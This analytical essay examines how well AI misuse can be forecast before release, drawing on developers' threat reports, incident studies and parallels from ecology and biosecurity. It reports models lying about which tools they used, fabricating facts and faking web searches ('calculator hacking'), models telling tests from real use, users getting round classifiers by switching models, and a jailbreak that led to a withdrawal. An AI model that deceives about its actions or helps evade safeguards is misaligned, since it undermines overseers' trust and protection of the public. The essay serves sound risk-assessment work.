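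Anthropic reported no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of copying. This is encouraging, given that it had held back Mythos Preview for fear of cyberattacks. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and some people had used other models instead. A researcher working on bird flu used Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. A platform serving other virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The card for a strong model can therefore name a misuse correctly, and the model's safeguards can block it, while the misuse continues on a weaker model or a competitor's.

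### The harms that reach the newspapers

Developers' threat reports focus on hackers and states, while press reports cover a different mix of cases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or 40%, which made it the most common cause. The rest had causes such as false statements by chatbots and the undisclosed use of AI in creative work.

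Most of the malicious incidents involved deepfakes. Criminals impersonated executives to defraud their companies, propagandists faked footage of politicians, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. Only three of all 499 incidents involved AI-written code, though the study predates the extortion and espionage cases of 2025.

The everyday harms that journalists report are mostly impersonation, scams and sexual images, whereas developers' most elaborate tests cover weapons and hacking. This mismatch is partly because the reported harms and the tests often involve different products. Claude cannot produce a deepfake video, so Anthropic had no reason to test for one. OpenAI, though, explicitly left GPT-4's image capabilities out of its 2023 system card. The mismatch is also partly deliberate, because one successful biological attack could do more damage than every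 incident in the collection.

A less defensible reason may be that the victims are usually not customers. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the woman shown in a fake image. They argue that developers have little incentive to protect such people unless an outside authority provides one. Grok fits that argument well, since its developer acted only after a public scandal and pressure from regulators.

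Li and colleagues also recorded incidents in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of its system. They found only six, or about 1%. This figure doesn't show how often developers are taken by surprise, because the researchers worked from public accounts, which rarely reveal what a developer had expected. A company can also anticipate a misuse and still do nothing about it.

### Why nobody can calculate a miss rate

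No one can calculate a miss rate, meaning the share of actual misuses that developers failed to name before release, because there is no complete list of misuses or even a fair sample.

Developers can publish only the misuse they detect, and they choose which of those cases to publish. This could bias the result in either direction. A company that prefers to publish novel cases, as Anthropic says it does, will make misuse look more surprising than it is. But a company also detects most easily the kinds of misuse it is already looking for, which makes misuse look more predictable. Suppose a developer had tested for the kinds of misuse involved in 100 of 200 harmful operations, and its monitoring catches 50 of those 100 but only 5 of the others. The developer would have foreseen 91% of the misuse it detected, but only 50% of all the misuse that occurred.

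The published cases probably also over-represent countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, such as China, Russia and Iran. Many of the users it caught were in these countries, and their attempts to hide their location gave investigators something to notice. An American fraudster with a normal account and a credit card may attract less suspicion.

Each company can observe only how people use its own service. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic said it could observe only the use of Claude, though it thought other leading models were probably being misused in similar ways. No company can see how people use downloaded models, and this gap matters most for sexual deepfakes. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion.

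Incident databases cover more developers but depend on what becomes public. Li and colleagues warn that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be overrepresented, while secret use of AI at work or university rarely appears. The databases also count events rather than victims, so a single fraudulent phone call and a scandal involving millions of images can each count as one incident. Harms that build up gradually may never appear, because they have no specific date.

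Even with a complete list, people would still disagree about what counts as naming a misuse. Anthropic foresaw the Russian case if a sentence about "deadly weapons" is enough to cover a drone swarm, but probably did not if it had to mention software that chooses targets without human approval.

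## Which features make a threat predictable?

Threats are easiest to foresee when the same thing has already happened elsewhere. Precedent is the only feature with statistical support, most of it from ecology. Other features, such as an existing motive or few steps between capability and harm, fit many cases in all three fields, but nobody has measured how much difference they make.

### What predicted arrival in Britain

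Peyton and colleagues tested whether five features of the 92 species on the 2013 list could explain which of them arrived:

- how the species feeds, for example as a predator, a plant-eater or a filter feeder;
- whether it lives on land, in fresh water or in the sea;
- how many pathways could bring it to Britain, such as ballast water or the pet trade;
- whether anyone had recorded it in Britain before;
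- how many of 16 nearby countries and territories had records of it before 2013.

Only the last two predicted arrival. In the statistical model, a species with an earlier British record had a 51.6% chance of arriving (95% confidence interval 32.9% to 69.9%), compared with 22.6% (13.2% to 35.8%) for a species without one. The chance also rose with the number of nearby countries that had the species. Peyton and colleagues connect both results with what ecologists call propagule pressure. Some individuals are more likely to succeed when more of them arrive and when they arrive more often.

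Of the species given the panel's top arrival score, 48% arrived, compared with 20% of the others. Earlier records separated likely from unlikely arrivals about as well, so an official with access to old records could have roughly matched the panel's scores by asking one yes-or-no question. The comparison makes this simple rule look slightly better than it is, because Peyton and colleagues fitted their model after the outcomes were known. The rule also needs a shortlist of harmful species, which the experts had supplied.

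The statistical evidence is not strong. Testing five features makes a false positive more likely than testing one, and a strict correction would require a *p*-value below 0.01. The published test statistics correspond to *p*-values of about 0.014 for earlier records and 0.038 for nearby countries. Peyton and colleagues also dropped the least significant features one at a time, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are. Both effects are still probably real, because ecologists studying many other animals and plants have linked success in a new country to a record of invasion elsewhere and to the number of individuals that arrive.

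Peyton and colleagues also acknowledge some circularity. Experts are more likely to know about a species that lives near Britain, and so more likely to list it and score it highly. People also look harder for a species once they know it can turn up. In the sea, where surveys are difficult, a population might even have survived unnoticed since the first record and then been counted as a new arrival.

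The three features that failed to predict arrival may still matter. Peyton and colleagues had high confidence in only 3% of the pathways they assigned. Counting pathways also doesn't measure how much traffic each one carries, and one busy shipping route could matter more than five quiet ones. Some groups were very small, with only three species classed as parasites. Finally, all 92 species had already passed the panel's filter, which removed those that seemed unlikely to arrive, so they may have differed too little in these features for an effect to show.

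### How often there is no precedent

A forecaster who relies on precedent will miss anything that is happening for the first time. In *Global rise in emerging alien species*, Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2018) measured how common such firsts are among alien species. They used a database of 16,019 species established outside their native range, which gives the year each was first recorded in a given country or island. A quarter of the first records from 2000 to 2005 were of species that nobody had previously recorded as alien anywhere.

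The share of new arrivals with no record of invasion was one in 16 for birds, about one in four for mammals, fishes and insects, one in three for plants and crustaceans, and one in two for molluscs. A scan limited to species with such a record could therefore catch nearly all new birds but at best half of new molluscs. Hulme objects that horizon scans start from lists of known invaders, and these shares give a rough estimate of how many species that approach would miss.

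Seebens and colleagues counted every established alien species, and most of those do little harm. Peyton and colleagues cite the result as showing that a quarter of invasive species have no history of invasion, but the share among harmful species could be higher or lower.

So many species seem to be invading for the first time mainly because trade keeps reaching new places. By the model's estimate, 65% of the bird species likely to become alien somewhere had already done so, compared with 24% of the insects. The supply of new invaders should have shrunk if trade had stayed within the same regions, but expanding trade and environmental change kept adding candidates. A new AI capability may similarly give people ways to cause harm that they did not have before.

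### What 832 banned accounts show

So far, hackers who use AI have mostly stuck to familiar techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted existing entries in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

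That result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they chose accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and an account doing something unrecognisable was less likely to make the sample. Other evidence supports it, though. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have used much the same small set of techniques for years, and that new names and technologies make it look as if more has changed than really has. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from around that summer's Black Hat security conference, which found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the known methods.

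In June 2026 the catalogue had an important gap, with no entry for a model that runs a whole operation, choosing what to do next and doing it without a person. That autonomy made the espionage campaign of November 2025 unusual. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, no more than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk had used. Someone checking the campaign's parts one by one would have found nothing new.

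MITRE has since narrowed the gap. Its *Updates* (2026) describes an October version of the catalogue with new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists prompt injection among the additions, which means feeding an AI system text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is a way of attacking or hijacking a model, which is different from having a model run the attack. Even a catalogue that specialists keep up to date tends to add a technique only after someone has used it.

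Guru and colleagues also asked what distinguished the most dangerous accounts. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the person, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), and the number of techniques used was only weakly related to the whole score (*r* = 0.27). A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that one measure can account for in another. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk, and the number of techniques for about 7%.

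The best marker was whether someone used the model to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But Anthropic designed the score and gives this activity one of the highest risk weights, which may explain part of the difference. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Nobody has compared the scores with the damage the accounts later caused.

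In early 2025, precedent would also have been a better guide to which techniques malicious users would adopt than to how dangerous those users would become. The most common techniques hardly changed between the two halves of the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both. But the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, perhaps partly because Anthropic became better at detecting serious cases.

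### Features that helped forecasters

The next table lists features that seem to make threats easier or harder to foresee, and what kind of evidence supports each.

| Feature | Effect on forecasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent elsewhere | Helps | Statistics for species; a count of techniques for hacking; cases in biosecurity |
| Existing motive and market | Helps | Cases |
| Many able actors | Helps | Cases, plus the number of nearby countries for species |
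| Few steps from capability to harm | Helps | Cases and one small laboratory trial |
| Visibility | Helps | Cases; habitat had no significant effect in the British data |
| An expert who knows the area | Helps | Cases |
| Secrecy | Hinders | Cases |
| New combinations of known parts | Hinders | Cases |
| Sudden fall in cost | Hinders | Cases |
| Harm that nobody asked about | Hinders | Cases |

Most of this evidence is weak, because anyone who picks features after seeing the outcomes can usually make them fit. A proper test would be to score a new set of threats on these features now and compare the scores with the outcomes in a few years.

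Even precedent can mislead. Iraq had biological weapons in the past, which made the false alarm of 2002 easier to believe. Raccoons had escaped in Britain before, so it was safe to predict another sighting, but they have still not established a wild population there.

Misuse is easier to predict when the motive already exists, because people mostly use new tools for things they already want to do. Criminals were making money from impersonation before AI could imitate a voice. Copying a competitor's model has obvious commercial value, and Brundage and colleagues described it in a 2018 scenario that later came true on a large scale. Trade similarly helps predict which species will arrive in a new place, as suggested by the American bullfrog, whose arrival score was lower after the EU banned its sale. Biological weapons have no comparable market, so forecasters have to guess the intentions of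 a few secretive groups.

Attackers also need a reason to use the new method. Terrorists who could already use an ordinary truck had no reason to use a driverless one.

The total amount of misuse is easier to predict when many people are capable of it, even if no individual is predictable. Suppose a million people could commit a certain fraud and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so this year. A forecaster should expect about 1,000 frauds and would almost never be wrong by more than 10%. If instead ten groups could each attempt a biological attack, with a one in 100 chance apiece, there is a 90% chance that none will try, so the year's outcome would usually not distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

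This calculation assumes that people act independently and that the forecaster knows the rate. OpenAI did not know the rate for GPT-3 and was surprised by how common some of the misuse it had anticipated was. People also copy one another, as they did after the first face-swapped videos appeared on Reddit. For species, the closest equivalent to many able actors is many nearby countries that a species could come from, although that is also a form of precedent.

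It is becoming harder to tell who is able to carry out an attack. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a city water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says the attacker had shown no expertise in the systems that control physical equipment. Yet within hours of entering the ordinary computer network, the attacker found a possible route to those systems and began to pursue it. A list of people with known industrial skills would not have included this attacker. The weak link between skill and risk among Anthropic's banned accounts suggests the case may not be exceptional.

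A threat is also easier to forecast when few steps separate having a capability from causing harm, because each step is one more thing to estimate. Nine of the British panel's top ten species arrived, but only two have established themselves. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite its resources, and most novices in Active Site's trial could not complete all three tasks. By contrast, someone who makes a sexual deepfake only has to share it to do serious harm.

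A threat that requires a long chain of steps can also be predictable, since a forecaster who expects it to fail will usually be right. UCL's delegates put burglar robots in their lowest group, and no cases are known. But when a long chain would end in catastrophe, a forecast that is usually right is not good enough.

Relevant expertise seems to help people identify threats. Peyton and colleagues suggest that the British panel may have missed some species because none of its members specialised in that group of organisms. RAINN, which specialises in sexual violence, foresaw the abuse of Grok's image tool, though by then the abuse was easy to predict. Expertise less clearly helps with estimating numbers, since the virologists did no better than the superforecasters at predicting success rates in Active Site's trial.

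### Features of the misses

Secrecy hides both the threat and the forecaster's mistakes. It kept Western agencies from realising how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was, and it helps propagandists who use downloaded models avoid detection. Even a species can go unnoticed if it is hard to identify or if nobody knows people are trading it.

A misuse that nobody discovers can't be scored, whether forecasters missed it or correctly warned of it. Visibility may also partly explain why the British panel did better with land invertebrates than with freshwater ones.

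New combinations of familiar parts are hard to list because there are so many. Guru and colleagues found 482 distinct techniques in use, which can form about 116,000 pairs and more than 18 million sets of three, far more than any panel could discuss. Most combinations are pointless, and forecasters can cover many useful ones with a broad description, as Brundage and colleagues did when they predicted more capable automated hacking. But a defender could not have learned from such a broad description that an attacker would connect a coding assistant to ordinary security-testing tools and have it carry out most of the attack.

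The anthrax letters of 2001 also combined familiar things, a well-known pathogen and the ordinary post. In ecology, a known species can behave in an unfamiliar way by spreading into conditions it does not occupy at home. Peyton and colleagues cite such shifts as one reason no scan is likely to predict every arrival.

A sudden fall in cost can make a rare misuse common even if nobody's motives change. Suppose a scam earns an average of $1 for each person contacted. If contacting someone takes $2 worth of labour, the scam loses money. If AI cuts that cost to 50 cents, the scam becomes profitable, and everyone already able and willing to run it has a reason to start. A forecaster has to predict both when the cost will fall and how low it must go for the misuse to be profitable, and a small error in either can make the forecast of scale badly wrong.

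Something like this probably happened with sexual deepfakes, once an app let people make them without technical skill. It may also explain the Chinese dating apps of 2026, whose operators ran thousands of invented personas at once without using any new technique. A new trade route can have the same effect for species by making a nearly impossible journey easy. In biosecurity, by contrast, the Bacchus team could buy everything it needed on the open market, but no wave of attacks followed. Cheaper equipment makes little difference if few people want the weapon, or if those who want it are held back by a lack of skill.

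Forecasters missed some threats mainly because of what they had chosen to study. By early 2018, sexual deepfakes had nearly every feature that should have made them easy to foresee, including precedent, demand, simple tools and visibility, but forecasters had organised their work around other harms. The British panel left a similar gap when it excluded microorganisms and garden plants, as did American officials when they focused on foreign attackers.

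The Mexican case suggests that forecasters may also miss a harm because the attacker has not thought of it. According to Dragos, the model identified the water utility's control network without anyone having prompted it about industrial systems. Dragos sells security for such networks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. If its account is right, a forecaster who had correctly identified the attacker's goals would still have missed one of the targets.

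## Can forecasts made before release be improved?

Forecasters could avoid some of their past mistakes without knowing anything more about the future. Lugar, for example, did not ask his experts for their reasons and had no measure of their skill at estimating. Developers have often tested models with prompts unlike the ones users write. Newer methods are meant to fix such weaknesses. They include questioning experts more carefully, replaying old conversations with a new model, matching new products to past incidents, and working through an attack step by step. Some of these methods have measurable benefits, but nobody has yet shown that any of them can predict how much misuse will follow a release.

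### Asking experts more carefully

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first answers alone. The experts then discuss their answers, each revises in private, and the organiser averages the revised answers. Working alone at first stops people from following the most confident speaker, while the discussion lets someone who knows of a relevant case tell the others. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that scientists should use a set procedure of this kind whenever they rely on expert judgement.

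One way to elicit estimates is to ask experts for four figures for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this method in 2010 on health experts and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.

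The procedure does not stop people from giving strange answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, used a version of it to ask nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would add to the risk of ransomware attacks. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for one part of the risk regardless of how capable the model was. Experts who disagree with everyone else have a reason to give wider ranges, and some of the nine did, but others barely adjusted theirs.

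The method of averaging forecasts also matters. If four experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the mean is 12% and the median is 3.5%. A developer could reach different decisions from the same four answers, depending on whether the best-informed or the least-informed expert gave the 40%.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to weight experts' forecasts by how well they answer test questions. The organiser asks every expert questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The experts answer with ranges, and those whose ranges are both reliable and narrow count for more in the final forecast. An expert who gives 90% ranges should miss the true value on about two of 20 test questions, and one who misses ten gets almost no weight.

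*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared this method with a simple average in 33 professional studies. The weighted forecast did better in 32, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke held some questions back for judging, the weighted forecast still did better in 26. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, while its statistical accuracy on those questions was somewhat lower than the simple average's.

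Good test questions about AI misuse are hard to find. The best ones would be about how common various kinds of misuse were after earlier releases, but developers know only some of the answers and seldom publish them. The forecasts of Active Site's trial could supply a few more questions. Even with good questions, an expert who is good at estimating last year's spam may be no better than anyone else at estimating the risk of an engineered epidemic.

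AI systems can now make such estimates too. A developer could update hundreds of forecasts before every release, whereas British ecologists repeat their scan only about every five years. But in forecasting contests, people write the questions beforehand, and the answers are usually known within months. A good score in such a contest would show little about how well an AI system would estimate very rare attacks, or whether it would think of a misuse that nobody asked about.

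### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried a method that needs no expert to imagine what users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
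2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model count the replies that fall into each known category of bad behaviour. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

The study applied the method to four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover the model's conduct, such as lying about which tools it has used.

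The simulation predicted fairly well whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%), and the usual test got it right in seven (54%).

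That comparison is a little unfair to the usual test. Three of its six errors were on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed any of the test prompts, so the test gave no direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the usual test seven times. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

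The simulation did no better than the even simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but in only three of the nine where they stayed about the same. Before a release, a developer can't be sure which categories will change.

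The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Last model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

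The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming the last model's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Forecasts for the two categories closest to misuse, help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing, were among the most accurate.

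Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 launched. They then improved the method and registered a second set in April, after the launch but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set did not significantly outperform either the usual test or the previous model's rates.

The method makes tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When asked to tell them apart, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of traditional test sessions as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outsiders can also use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With that older data, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse 64% of the time.

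The simulation has a more basic limit as a forecast of misuse, because it counts what a model writes, not what people do with it. A reply that helps with a crime counts once, whether the user was curious or went on to commit the crime. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it would probably not detect misuse made up of many harmless-looking requests, such as the Chinese dating apps or the copying of models.

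Old conversations also can't contain uses that nobody has tried yet. Some people turn to a new model because it can do something the last one could not. Before coding agents existed, no sample of conversations could have included a criminal using one to extort 17 organisations. The main forecasts also left out business accounts, developers' direct access to the models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The extortion and espionage cases of 2025 both involved Anthropic's equivalent of Codex. OpenAI ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions, but those came from its own employees, who are unlikely to use a coding agent the way criminals would.

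A sample can miss very rare events even when it includes the right kind of use. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a catastrophic reply, a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Matching new products to past incidents

Many forecasters overlooked harms that had already happened elsewhere, so a tool that finds relevant precedents could help. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built one in *RiskLens*, using records of 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a developer enters a description of a product, OpenAI's model GPT-4o classifies the product by eight features, including its technology, field of use and intended users. The tool then scores every past incident by how many of these features it shares with the product and how similar the two descriptions are, giving the most weight to a shared technology. It shows the developer the five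 incidents with the highest scores.

For an email marketing service, for example, the tool suggested a case where researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, suggested a case where Amazon's voice assistant had told a user to attempt a dangerous challenge.

Tang and colleagues trained the tool on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products that appeared over the next 20 months. For each product, GPT-4o compared the tool's first suggestion with the simpler method's, and it chose the tool's for 128 of the 150 (85.3%).

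This result is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on which Tang and colleagues trained the tool. The tool may partly have learned to make suggestions that GPT-4o rates highly. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 pairs of suggestions from an earlier test, and 43 of those judgments matched GPT-4o's. This is reassuring, but a check by someone outside the team would be stronger evidence.

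A win also shows only that GPT-4o rated one incident more relevant than another, not that anyone later used the product to cause a similar harm. Testing that would require following the 150 products for several years and counting how many of the harms that occurred had appeared among the suggestions. The count would be incomplete because many small products will never feature in a public incident report.

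The tool helps least with new kinds of products. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products in the older data and 18% in the newer data. Early makers of these agents had few past incidents to learn from.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people with AI experience use the tool. Participants rated their own risk plans more highly afterwards, but the study had no comparison group. Participants also noted that the eight features omitted things such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and differences in national law. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the tool then won 91.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, up from 86.2% in the original test. The researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise does not prove that the suggestions improved.

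Reminders about vulnerable groups could still help, because many forecasters overlooked sexual deepfakes. A tool like this would probably have shown xAI earlier cases of such deepfakes before it launched Grok's image generator, but xAI could easily have found them without a database.

### Describing the attacker

Tests of a model also depend on who the testers imagine using it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) did not describe the attackers they had in mind for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The start-up Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on computing.

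Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before they start testing:

- skill with AI;
- knowledge of the relevant field;
- size and structure of the group;
- equipment and facilities;
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
- time, from less than a day to more than six months.

These details can change the result of a test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts. An attacker with time for five attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with time for 100 has a chance of more than 99%. A developer that reports only the 23% figure has assumed, perhaps unintentionally, that attackers will stop after five attempts. Profiles would also make it clearer which attackers a study does not cover. Active Site, for example, tested novices who worked alone for eight weeks, so its results provide little evidence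 about what a trained team could do in a year.

Each attribute has four or five levels, which makes 12,500 possible combinations. Developers can test only a few, and the scheme does not include how common each one is. It also leaves out motive, although a forecast of misuse depends on how many people want to cause harm. Sorting attackers by skill may become less informative, since skill was only weakly related to risk among the accounts that Anthropic banned. Nobody has yet tested whether Zhang's scheme leads to better forecasts.

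### Multiplying through an attack

A quantitative risk model starts with a particular kind of attacker and target and estimates the damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this basic formula:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, which experts estimate assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. To estimate the effect of AI, they answer the same questions for models of increasing ability. For example, they might be told the hardest programming task that a model can reliably solve, then asked how likely a criminal group using that model would be to complete a given step.

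The following example uses invented numbers for an extortion attack with three steps. Each low figure is half the best guess, and each high figure is double it.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of then stealing valuable data | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 20% | 40% | 80% |
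| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $1 million | $64 million | $4.1 billion |

Each estimate is off by at most a factor of two, but the highest total is about 4,000 times the lowest. All six estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the total has a 90% chance of falling between roughly $12 million and $350 million, which is still a thirtyfold range.

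Now suppose that a new AI model raises the chance of success at each step from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three steps rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, and expected damage almost doubles, to $125 million. The ratio between the two damage totals is more reliable than either total, because errors in the estimated number of groups, number of attempts and damage per success cancel out if AI does not change those quantities.

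In practice, AI may change all of them. In their report on cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues built nine such models, for attacks from simple phishing to espionage by leading states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For all nine, the team also prompted language models to answer as different kinds of security specialist.

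Where human experts and language models both gave estimates, they mostly agreed about the chances of success, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, for which the models' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these figures are multiplied together, lowering all three by 70% would reduce the total to about one thirty-seventh. In practice, the experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the models' estimate.

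The ranges also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The models' estimates are therefore least certain for the systems that a developer most needs to judge, those more powerful than any yet released.

Some of the results are hard to believe. The AI of late 2025 was predicted to increase the risk in seven of the nine scenarios but reduce it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges in the models' estimates. A month before the report came out, Anthropic described a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. Nobody has shown that this group was as capable as those in the scenario, but the case makes the predicted reduction in espionage risk look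 doubtful.

The calculation also leaves out some connections between its parts. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably try them, and defenders will respond. If a developer's tests underestimate a model's abilities, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. The errors would then be correlated, and the true uncertainty in the invented example would be more than thirtyfold.

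Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the models useful for showing experts which estimates they disagree about and for producing predictions that can be proved wrong. One model predicts that ransomware groups that both lock and steal data will attack substantially more often once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. Security companies could check this prediction against their own records, though other changes in AI and crime over the same period would make it hard to establish the cause of any increase.

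The nine scenarios lean towards attacks that are already common, which Murray and colleagues consider reasonable for forecasts covering about a year. A modeller has to know the steps of an attack before estimating them, so a completely new kind of attack would need a different method.

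## What should a release decision assume about misuse nobody has foreseen?

A developer should assume that even a careful list of possible misuses is incomplete. Whether that justifies holding a model back depends mainly on how quickly the developer could notice and stop an unlisted misuse and how much harm people could do before then. Releasing in stages and correcting mistakes is often reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. It is much harder to defend when a single attack could be catastrophic or when people can download the weights.

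### Learning from use or waiting for safety

OpenAI made the case for gradual release in its 2022 review of GPT-3. It analysed the risks beforehand, started with a small number of users, tried riskier uses in pilot studies, monitored what people did and reviewed what had gone wrong. The company said this had given it insights it "couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". The record supports this, since OpenAI learned about the medical spam, and how little the caps on text length achieved, only once people were using the model.

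People who never used the model may be harmed as developers learn these lessons, for example by buying a useless medicine. OpenAI said the lessons applied most to developers that offer a model as a service, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

The opposing view is that developers should hold a model back until they have shown that releasing it is safe enough, because some harms cannot be undone. Anthropic took this position on Mythos Preview. It warned in May 2026 that if a company released a similar model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily.

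The argument is strongest for downloadable weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But people can also run downloaded models without sending data to the provider, adapt them to their own work and use them for some kinds of safety research, and AISI does not conclude that all weights should stay private.

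A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this method in over 99% of cases and restored access on 1 July.

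Anthropic had held back one model in April, but in June it objected to the withdrawal of another. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that a standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is sound, because a rule to hold models back until safety is shown means little unless it specifies how much safety is enough.

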